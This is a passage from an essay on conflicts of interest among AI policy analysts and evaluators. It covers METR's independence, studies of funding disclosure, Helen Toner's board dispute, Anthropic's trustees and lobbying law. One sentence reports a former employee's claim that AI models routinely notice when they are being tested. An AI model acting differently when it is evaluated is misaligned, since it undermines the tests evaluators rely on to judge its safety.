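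Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, relying partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard. He adds that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

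This argument is better than the one about shares because it doesn't depend on five links all being true. A researcher is more likely to go easy on a friend than on a company whose success might slightly enlarge a foundation that might fund her. But the accountants' standard would be hard to meet in a field this small, and METR at least publishes the ties that Gyges cites against it.

The access Anthropic gave METR in October partly answers him. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for things like customer data, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad result. But the arrangement doesn't give METR a right to stay. In September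 Protos described the agreement as lasting eight weeks, and METR will have to ask the company it has just assessed if it wants longer.

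## What disclosing funding does to trust

Gyges' case against METR rests partly on social ties that METR itself reported, so he would have had less evidence against an evaluator that hadn't disclosed its ties. Disclosure, which means telling readers or officials about funding and other ties, is still the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. Supporters claim that it lets readers discount biased work, deters bias, and earns trust. Researchers have tested these claims mostly on doctors, journal reviewers and students, and the results are less encouraging than disclosure's popularity suggests.

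### Whether readers adjust for funding

Doctors can react strongly when they learn that a drug company paid for a trial. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or didn't mention funding. The trials also varied in rigor.

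Naming a company as the trial's funder lowered the odds of a higher rating from doctors by 37% for rigour, 29% for confidence in the results and 32% for willingness to prescribe the drug, compared with naming no funder. Compared with naming the NIH, it lowered the odds of being willing to prescribe by 48%. If half of the doctors would have prescribed a drug after an NIH-funded trial, only about a third would have prescribed it after the same trial funded by a company. According to NEJM Clinician, the company version also gave the lead author a financial tie to the firm, so the doctors were reacting to two conflicts of interest.

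The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones, but they trusted company-funded trials less whatever the methods. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains why this might be rational. A company may withhold data or leave bad results unpublished, and a reader can't see that in a summary. But nobody knows how much less doctors should trust these trials. If Anthropic paid for a careful study of what licensing would cost, an aide who thought like these doctors would trust it less than the same study from a government agency, and we couldn't say whether he was too distrustful.

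A French experiment found a much smaller effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Each of 354 general practitioners read one summary without knowing the experiment's purpose. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the company raised confidence by 0.2 points, and naming both the company and the trial authors' ties lowered it by 0.4. Chance could easily explain both differences. However, the researchers had planned the experiment to detect only large effects, and a loss of up to 1.3 points remains possible.

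The most realistic test was a trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) sent authors' conflict statements to some reviewers and not to others, and reported the results in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*. Reviewers who got the statements rated manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who didn't rated them 2.70. When the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it were, if anything, slightly more generous, with an average rating of 2.96 compared with 2.85 from those who didn't.

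In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who answered recalled seeing the statements, so they hadn't simply missed them. They also said that conflicts of interest matter and that they could correct for them. John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers how to make this correction. A reviewer who learns that an author consults for a drug company could recommend rejection, check the methods twice or do nothing.

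The aide has the same problem. If the licensing memo says that Coefficient pays half of the think tank's budget, he still has to decide whether to halve the analyst's 10% estimate or ignore it. Like Kesselheim's doctors, he reads a short text and can't inspect the methods. But like the French doctors and the journal reviewers, he probably reads one document at a time, so the funder's name stands out less than it would beside two others. He would probably discount the estimate more if a rival lobbyist pointed out the grant.

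A biased number may influence a reader even after he decides to ignore it. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. An analyst's 10% could likewise raise the aide's own estimate even after he has read about her funding, though less so if he already had a firm view.

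### Whether disclosure deters bias

Disclosure might make an adviser more careful because she knows that readers will be suspicious. It might also make her less careful. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports this effect in an experiment where advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in jars.

They paid 147 students to act as advisers or guessers. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In some of the sessions with this conflict, the guessers received a note in large type disclosing it. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

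| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average advice** | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| **Average guess** | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| **Average error** | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, but guessers increased the amount they subtracted from it by less than $2.50. The average guess with disclosure came very close to the true average, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were less accurate, and the guessers tended to earn less.

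Cain describes a second experiment that dealt with some of these weaknesses. It involved 261 people and the sale prices of four houses. People were better at judging house prices, and each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds, so advisers could build a reputation. Advisers with a conflict still suggested higher prices when they disclosed it, averaging $255,394 compared with $236,137 when they didn't. The effects on earnings were also similar to those in the first experiment.

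Cain and his colleagues give two explanations that could both apply to a policy memo. An analyst who believes 10% might write 20% because she expects the aide to halve her estimate once he reads about her funding. Or she might feel that she has done her duty by naming her funder on the first page and needn't work as hard on the case against licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again found that disclosure can backfire.

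Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can build a reputation, when the audience can punish bad advice, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. In one of them, an adviser who gave bad advice was always penalized if the audience chose to impose a penalty. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection is fair for forecasts, because nobody can show within a year that an analyst who wrote 20% really believed 10%. Her account of what a bill says or how many staff an agency has is much easier to check, so disclosure could deter her from slanting those parts of the memo.

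In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI policy analysts do compete for officials' attention, but aides on deadline rarely have time to compare them.

The coin-jar advisers couldn't turn down the payment that created their conflict, but a think tank can refuse a grant. John and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that researchers may hesitate to accept a tie they know they'll have to disclose. If they are right, most of the benefit of disclosure could come from discouraging such ties before anyone writes a memo, and the experiments on advice wouldn't measure that benefit.

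### Whether disclosure earns trust

Polls suggest that Americans want think tanks to be open about money. In a 2018 poll by Cast From Clay, a British communications firm, only 20% trusted what think tanks say. In its 2022 poll, 48% considered think tank and policy experts valuable to society, compared with 55% for journalists and 60% for lawyers. Responsible Statecraft's *New poll shows people distrust think tanks even more than media* reports that the main reason people gave for questioning an expert was a suspected hidden agenda, closely followed by unclear funding.

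People who distrust secrecy won't necessarily trust a think tank more once they know its donors. The journal reviewers said conflicts mattered, but knowing about them hadn't changed their ratings. Some think tanks have gained influence while keeping their donors secret. Heritage doesn't publish its donors' names and opposes rules requiring it to, yet by Fagan's account it rose very quickly. AEI doesn't name its donors either, though it requires its scholars to disclose conflicts.

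Disclosure seems to earn trust in some relationships. The Incidental Economist mentions studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after learning of a conflict of interest, and Cain cites research in which managers who volunteered bad financial news seemed more credible, at least for a while. An aide who has worked with an analyst for two years might likewise take her disclosure as a sign of honesty, but if her advice is biased, trusting her more makes him worse off.

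Disclosure may also lead people to follow advice they trust less. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which advisers disclosed a conflict of interest and the people they advised then felt pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when people could decide away from the adviser. An aide who reads a memo alone should feel little of this pressure, but he might feel more if the analyst mentions her funding in person and then asks what he thinks.

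### What witnesses must tell the House

Outside witnesses before House committees must disclose some of their funding under the Truth in Testimony rule. As quoted on a U.S. House of Representatives disclosure form, the rule covers federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments that relate to the subject of the hearing and that the witness or an organization she represents received in the past 36 months. A U.S. House of Representatives (2021) form asks for the amount and country of origin of foreign payments.

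The rule doesn't cover money from American foundations or companies. An analyst whose think tank depends on Coefficient could testify in favour of licensing and fill in the form honestly without mentioning Coefficient. A witness from METR would probably have to report recent money from the British government's AI Security Institute, if it related to the hearing, but could leave out money from American foundations.

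The rule also leaves much to the witness's judgment. Witnesses state on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* whether they represent themselves or an organization, and those who speak only for themselves may not have to report their employer's money. Axios' *First look* (2021) described a proposal by Representative Jim Banks to close this gap for foreign funding. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that some think tank witnesses interpreted "related" very narrowly, and noted that each committee has to enforce the rule for its own witnesses.

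At a May 2019 hearing on China's influence in Europe, three of the four witnesses came from think tanks with money from European countries that had an apparent interest in the subject. Only two disclosed it, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop. Outsiders can sometimes catch such omissions by comparing witnesses' disclosure forms with a think tank's published list of donors, but Responsible Statecraft (2021) found that many of the think tanks that testify most often on foreign affairs don't publish a list as full as the Center for Strategic and International Studies does. The forms can have legal consequences. Responsible Statecraft reports that prosecutors cited them in an indictment alleging that a Korea specialist had testified three times without revealing that she was acting as a foreign agent.

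### What think tanks publish voluntarily

In early 2025 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, released a searchable database of funding for leading foreign policy think tanks. At its panel *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), it reported that they had received $35 million from defence companies over five years, $110 million from foreign governments and $1.5 billion from the US government, mostly the Department of Defense. Michael Hartmann of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, said these totals are probably low because they rely on what think tanks disclose. A think tank that lists every donor can therefore look more compromised in the database than one that lists none.

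Ratings of openness, such as Transparify's, avoid that problem, but they measure only how fully think tanks disclose their funding, so a think tank with one dominant donor can do well as long as it says so. Another panellist, Estefanía Terán Valdez of the think tank network On Think Tanks, defended putting transparency ahead of neutrality, arguing that researchers can have an interest and still do rigorous work. Hartmann said that a donor's name is relevant to how far a reader should trust a study but isn't enough to decide it.

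Disclosing a funder helps readers least when every source has a similar tie. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear weapons policy, told the panel that all 45 of the leading think tanks in his field take some money from parties with an interest in it. A reader who discounts all 45 equally is no closer to knowing which one to believe. An aide who learns that most AI evaluators share the same funders has much the same problem.

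AI organizations also disclose different things about their funding, which makes them hard to compare. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it, takes no corporate money and lists the foundations that support it. It says these foundations' grants are generally not tied to particular projects.

| Organization | What it publishes about its money | What this alone doesn't show |
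|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | Names of funders, with the amounts and dates of grants | What share of its income each funder provides |
| **METR** | Names of funders, though not a complete list | How much each gives, and who is behind the pooled funds |
| **Transluce** | Shares of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether a few large donors account for most of the money |
| **AI Now Institute** | Names of current foundation supporters | How far it depends on any one of them |

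To judge how much an organization would suffer if it annoyed a funder, the aide needs to know both who the funder is and what share of the organization's income it provides. Epoch AI comes closest to disclosing its funders' names, and Transluce comes closest to disclosing their shares.

The aide also learns little about the memo's author from information about the organization, and might want to know whether the author consults for an AI company or owns shares in one. More than 5,400 medical journals use a standard form on which each author reports such ties from the previous three years, and a think tank could attach a similar form to a memo.

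### When hiding a grant would pay

If the analyst's memo is sound, she may lose some of the aide's trust for no good reason by naming her funder. If she hides the funder and he finds out later, he may trust her even less. Suppose she would lose 10 points of trust on a 100-point scale by disclosing the funder, and 40 if he found out later. Hiding the funder has a lower expected loss only if the chance that he finds out is below 10/40, or 25%.

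For many AI policy groups, the chance of discovery is much higher than that. Coefficient publishes many of its grants, and in September 2026 bloggers and reporters were tracing METR's funding through several layers of foundations. A donor who gives through a pooled fund may never be identified, so groups are most tempted to keep quiet about those donors.

The 40 points are a guess, because Kesselheim, Buffel du Vaure, John and Cain all compared people who knew about a conflict from the start with people who didn't, and none measured what happens when readers discover it later. Zhang's experiment gives a hint, since Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who had. But that was a political endorsement, and a grant might surprise people less or matter less to them.

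The arithmetic also includes only the effect on the analyst's reputation. The aide would want to know who paid for the memo even if he isn't sure how to use the information. If the analyst hides the grant because she thinks he would overreact, she has decided for him how much it should matter.

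## Jobs, shares and board seats at AI companies

An analyst whose think tank takes no industry money can still have a personal reason to be lenient or harsh toward an AI company. She may have worked for one, hope to work for one, own part of one or sit on a body that oversees one. Ending one of these ties may leave the others in place.

### How each tie affects an analyst's work

An analyst who used to work at OpenAI may protect her old colleagues, or attack them if she left after a quarrel. Even without strong feelings, she may have absorbed beliefs that people there take for granted, such as that a company has to build dangerous models in order to study them. She can't undo her past employment, but its influence probably fades, and a co-author who never worked there can question what seems obvious to her.

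The hope of a future job at an AI company mostly biases analysts in the company's favour. In *Inside the Hidden World of Think Tanks* (Bateman and Cuéllar, 2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says some scholars go against their better judgement because they want funding, attention or a different career. An analyst who would like to join Anthropic next year may not want people there to remember her for a memo on how to license the company. But the hope of a job doesn't always make people softer, because an evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a company's model also shows the company that she is worth hiring. This hope is hard to disclose because an analyst has nothing definite to report until she applies. A promise not to take such a job for a year or two after the work would at least weaken the incentive.

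Shares and options are easier to value. For years OpenAI gave staff profit units with capped payouts, and in January 2026 it switched to ordinary restricted stock, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). Anthropic uses options and restricted stock. Ordinary shares, unlike units that have reached their cap, let the holder gain from any further growth.

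Suppose the analyst left Anthropic with $1 million of shares, and a licensing law would cut the company's value by 5%. If Congress took her advice to pass it, she would lose $50,000. But licensing might instead keep out smaller rivals and raise Anthropic's value by 5%, and then the same advice would earn her $50,000. The Senate aide reading her memo may not know which is more likely, so he can't tell which way to correct for her shares. She can solve this by selling them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions public officials who own equity in companies they regulate, so the aide's boss may have the same conflict.

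A board seat can create a conflict even if the director owns no shares. She has legal duties to the organization and learns things she can't publish, and readers may treat what she does publish as a hint about what she knows. She can resign or keep the company out of her research. Helen Toner did neither. While on OpenAI's board, she co-wrote a paper that discussed the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to it.

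### Helen Toner's paper

Toner was director of strategy at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and had sat on OpenAI's board since 2021. The board governed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and it owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors.

In October 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It focused on costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they are insincere. In one example, they compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They gave OpenAI some credit for publishing a report on the risks of its GPT-4 model, but thought the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed the report by setting off a rush among rivals. They saw Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude as a sign that it was willing to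 avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper. He said criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and he considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Both of them had a point. As a researcher, Toner owed readers her honest view, and it would have been odd to leave the best-known AI company out of a paper on AI companies' safety promises. As a director, she was supposed to look after OpenAI and could raise her doubts in the boardroom. The comparison was a CSET analyst's reading of public events, but an investigator could treat it as a director's admission. She could reply that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, and that warning about a race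 served it. Disclosure wouldn't have resolved the conflict, because her board seat was already public and that was why Altman objected.

Toner's seat on OpenAI's board would have led readers to expect bias in its favour, so her criticism of the company was more credible than the same criticism from a competitor. However, she had once worked at Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky had been on OpenAI's board before her and is married to Anthropic's president. A suspicious reader could attribute her praise of Anthropic to that connection. Nobody has shown that it affected the paper, but the case illustrates how hard it is to predict the direction of bias from one tie.

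Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. The *New Yorker* reported that he gave some directors the impression that others already agreed. A person familiar with his view told the magazine that he had been clumsy but hadn't tried to manipulate anyone. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Toner gave up her board seat but kept her job at CSET.

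The paper probably wasn't the main reason for Altman's dismissal. Toner has said that the board was already discussing removing him, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* notes that another director, Ilya Sutskever, had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman shouldn't run the company. But she could have avoided the dispute over the paper by leaving Imbrie and Daniels to write it. Her recusal would have caused CSET little difficulty, though CSET would still have been publishing a judgement on OpenAI while employing one of its directors.

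### Think tank leaders on Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body set up in 2023 whose five "financially disinterested" trustees can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Several trustees have come from think tanks that advise governments on AI.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Jason Matheny** | Chief executive of RAND | Founding trustee in 2023, left that December |
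| **Richard Fontaine** | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Joined in June 2025 |
| **Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar** | President of the Carnegie Endowment | Joined on 21 January 2026 |
| **Ben Bernanke** | Distinguished fellow at Brookings and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Joined in July 2026 |

The trustees have real but limited power. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to draft the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees receive notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information. Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

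Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust alone elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who needs the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control. The Trust's powers still make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?* A think tank president who joins the Trust therefore helps to choose the directors of a company that his own staff may want regulated.

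Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity or share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, though its announcement of Bernanke's appointment doesn't give the amount. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Morley and colleagues say they must consider the views of the chief executive and directors, but the company has no veto, so Fontaine would probably keep his seat if CNAS published a paper Anthropic disliked.

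The trustees' reputations are harder to separate from the company. They agreed to help hold Anthropic to its mission, so if an analyst who works for a trustee found that the company had behaved recklessly, she would also be suggesting that the Trust had failed. The trustee might be reluctant to believe her even though he owns no shares.

RAND dealt with the problem by ending Matheny's role as an Anthropic trustee. He still held the seat when RAND's staff helped with President Biden's executive order in autumn 2023. Anthropic later said he stepped down that December to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Nobody has shown that his seat affected RAND's advice, and the order's reporting duties gave Anthropic more work, but an official who knew about the seat could fairly have asked whether it influenced the advice.

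At CNAS and Carnegie, the two roles overlapped for longer. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it named his job at CNAS but didn't mention any plan for him to stay out of the think tank's AI research. Anthropic (2026) did the same with Cuéllar and added that he planned to leave Carnegie in July, so he expected to hold both positions for about six months.

During that time he recorded the Carnegie podcast on think tanks. He called Carnegie "totally committed to unbiased, objective, nonpartisan" analysis and contrasted it with corporate policy teams, which have "an angle". Bateman and Cuéllar discussed AI models and Carnegie's funding, but Cuéllar's seat on Anthropic's Trust doesn't come up in the transcript. Although Anthropic had announced the seat in January, a listener wondering how independent Carnegie is from AI companies would have wanted to know about it.

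Recusal is difficult for someone who runs a think tank. Suppose the president of the analyst's think tank is an Anthropic trustee and promises not to read her licensing memo. He still decides her budget and promotion, and she knows which company he helps to oversee. He could hand over everything to do with AI to someone else, but if AI is a large part of the think tank's work, he would be giving up much of his job. Bernanke doesn't run Brookings, so he can stay out of its AI research more easily.

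The same few people also keep reappearing in these roles. Paul Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation on 9 September 2026, becoming one of only two of its eleven members who aren't also on the company's board. The other nine have a version of Toner's problem, because they must serve both a charitable mission and a business with investors.

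### Giving up shares before speaking

Some employees have risked or given up shares to criticize an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as AI became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's earned shares and released most former staff from their promises. Kokotajlo couldn't have known it would do this when he refused to sign.

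Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got more than 115 million views. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares start to vest after six. He told her, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." But he kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

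NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon about his OpenAI shares, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and that he could take the moral high ground by giving them up, but said he liked the money. This makes him look inconsistent, but it doesn't make his warning less credible. He has accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and rules that slowed them down would probably make his shares less valuable, so any bias from the shares should lead him to play down the danger.

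Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be much less likely to do it. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the Anthropic shares and then resigned. Giving up the shares also helps to answer the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. But attention brings rewards too, and a former employee with a famous resignation post may get offers that make up for some of the loss.

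Sincerity tells officials much less about whether the warning is accurate. Suppose 60% of researchers at frontier companies would believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% would believe in it even if it weren't. The Senate aide starts with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and then becomes certain that one randomly chosen researcher believes in the danger. His new estimate should be

(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.4) ≈ 0.15%.

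If the aide already took the researcher at his word, the researcher giving up his shares gives the aide no new reason to believe him. More resignations would add less evidence than they seem to, because colleagues who see the same evidence and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. The people who resign in public are also not a random sample of employees.

Supporters of whistleblowers reply that insiders know things outsiders can't, and this is clearly true of some facts. Outsiders didn't know about OpenAI's exit agreements until former staff and reporters exposed them, and the documents proved that the complaints were right. Coxon told Mills that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, a claim that evaluators with enough access can check.

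However, Coxon's main claim was a forecast. David Sacks, the Trump administration's technology adviser, objected that Coxon hadn't produced a hidden memo or an incident that Anthropic had covered up. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter amuseonx, reports the objection and notes that when *Wired* asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." It also emphasizes how quickly advocacy groups shared the post, but organized publicity doesn't make someone insincere or wrong. Sacks is right that officials should treat a forecast differently from a leaked document.

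Insiders at AI companies have some advantage in forecasting. They see models months before the public does, and they know how seriously their managers take safety. They know less about how governments will respond or how well the rest of society can defend itself. People who already expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to take jobs at these companies.

Inside knowledge doesn't settle what to do, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning and put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10%, but he stayed. Coxon told the Stanford audience in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to an AI company. He doesn't doubt that the risk is real, but he is unsure where he can do the most good. An official deciding on a licensing law faces a question much more like the second one.

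### Choosing a remedy

The experiments on disclosure didn't compare it with selling shares, staying out of the work or waiting between jobs, so an analyst or her employer has to judge each remedy mainly by what it changes.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Divestment** | Shares and options | Friendships, habits of thought and hopes of a job | Lost gains, and some private companies restrict sales |
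| **Recusal** | Board seats and recent jobs | The person's influence over colleagues | The work loses someone who knows the company well |
| **Waiting period** | Moves between companies and policy jobs | Any tie that lasts longer than the wait | Fewer people to hire from a small field |
| **Disclosure** | Past jobs and other ties that can't be ended | The tie itself | Little time, but possibly some of the reader's trust |

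Divestment is the most complete remedy for a conflict of interest created by shares, because it ends the financial interest instead of leaving readers to allow for it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divested in 2024 when critics pointed to his stake in an AI safety start-up. Donating shares to a charity the donor controls is a less complete remedy, because a fall in their price would still reduce what she can give away.

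Waiting periods deal with conflicts that don't exist yet. Before joining Anthropic's Trust, Cuéllar had co-led a working group on frontier AI for the state of California with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs an AI company. He had no tie to Anthropic's Trust to disclose at the time, and nothing suggests that he expected the seat. A rule that members couldn't accept a role at a frontier company for a year afterward would have spared him the question of whether the prospect of one influenced his work. The same rule might also have discouraged good people from joining, and a longer one could do more harm than good in a field where most of the experts have worked for a frontier company or may want to.

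An analyst who left Anthropic two years ago and still owns shares should sell them before she starts on a memo about AI licensing. If she can't sell in time, a colleague should write it. After selling them, she can state her old job on the first page and ask someone who has never worked for an AI company to check her cost estimates. Excluding her altogether would be a waste, because she knows how a frontier company might get around a licensing law.

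The president of her think tank has a harder choice if he also helps to oversee Anthropic. He has no shares to sell, and he can't recuse himself from AI work without giving up much of his job. Matheny left the Trust, which seems the right choice for anyone who runs an organization that advises governments on AI, even though Anthropic then loses trustees who understand policy.

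## How the law separates research from lobbying

A think tank that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. Most American think tanks are 501(c)(3) organizations, tax-exempt charities whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, they may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose any candidate. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation explains in *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) that the restrictions on tax-exempt organizations generally get tighter as the tax benefits grow.

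Lobbying is a narrower category than advocacy. An analyst can endorse a bill in public without lobbying, so the legal limits on lobbying are a poor guide to who is an honest broker.

### What counts as lobbying

The Code of Federal Regulations defines two kinds of lobbying in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. Direct lobbying is communication with a legislator or a legislator's staff that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is communication with the public that meets the same two conditions and also encourages people to act. A charity encourages action if it tells readers to write to their senators, prints a senator's phone number or names the senators who are undecided.

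"Specific legislation" includes a proposal that nobody has introduced yet. If the analyst tells the Senate aide that Congress should license frontier developers, and attaches bill language, she is probably lobbying even though no licensing bill exists. Telling him only that she sees a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't lobbying, because charities can discuss broad problems as long as they don't address the merits of a particular proposal.

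Under the tax rules, attempts to influence government agencies mostly don't count as lobbying. In the regulation's example, a state passes a law requiring day care providers to have licences, and a charity can send the responsible agency a detailed set of draft rules without this being lobbying. By the same reasoning, RAND's help with President Biden's executive order wouldn't have been lobbying, though it may have influenced policy more than most memos to Congress do.

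### How a study can endorse a bill

A charity isn't lobbying when it distributes "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the name, the work can take a side, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion.

In one of the regulation's examples, a charity studies a pesticide while the Senate is considering a ban. The study concludes that the pesticide is extremely harmful, calls the ban "an appropriate and much needed remedy", and names undecided senators on the committee. The study isn't lobbying, because it also covers the pesticide's advantages and doesn't tell readers to contact anyone. It would become lobbying if the charity added a sentence asking readers to write to the undecided senators.

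Other examples show how a charity can fail the fairness test. In one, a charity distributes a fact sheet that leaves out every experiment that contradicts its conclusion. In another, a charity makes two television programmes, one for a ban and one against, but shows the first on a Thursday evening and the second at seven on a Sunday morning.

In *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*, the advocacy group Alliance for Justice recommends this exception to non-profits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

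A second exception covers technical advice that a legislative body or committee has requested in writing. A letter from one senator's aide isn't enough, so without a written request from the committee itself, the analyst writing about licensing would have to rely on the exception for nonpartisan analysis.

Her honest broker memo isn't lobbying, because it compares five options and recommends none. Her advocate's memo probably counts as lobbying, because it mentions incident reporting only to dismiss it. If she added a fair account of the case against licensing, the advocate's memo would probably qualify for the exception, even with the same recommendation on the first page.

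The stealth memo, which ranks licensing first without recommending it, is harder to classify. A tax official might say that the ranking reflects a view on licensing, but the analyst could answer that she only reported numbers. The tax rules may therefore be easier on an analyst who hides her recommendation than on one who states it, whereas Pielke judges the analyst who hides it more harshly.

Research can also become lobbying after the charity has finished it. Suppose a charity spends $5,000 on a balanced report meant mainly for a campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact their legislators. If the charity had hardly distributed the report before, both the $5,000 and the cost of the mailing count as grassroots lobbying. If it had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, as similar organizations usually do, only the mailing counts. If an unrelated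 group uses the report in its own campaign, the research costs count only with clear and convincing evidence that the two groups worked together.

### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying must form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law doesn't define "substantial". The IRS, the American tax agency, considers all the circumstances, including money spent and the time of both staff and volunteers. The Joint Committee on Taxation cites a 1955 case in which lobbying that made up less than 5% of a charity's activities wasn't substantial, and a 1974 case in which lobbying that made up 16–20% of spending was. Between those two rulings, another court rejected percentages as a test. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

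Most charities can replace this test with a formula by filing a short form under section 501(h) of the tax code. The formula applies to exempt-purpose spending, which includes programmes, salaries and overheads but not fundraising. A think tank that spends $4 million a year would calculate its limit like this.

| Part of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **First $500,000** | 20% | $100,000 |
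| **Next $500,000** | 15% | $75,000 |
| **Next $500,000** | 10% | $50,000 |
| **Remaining $2.5 million** | 5% | $125,000 |
| **Total** | | **$350,000** |

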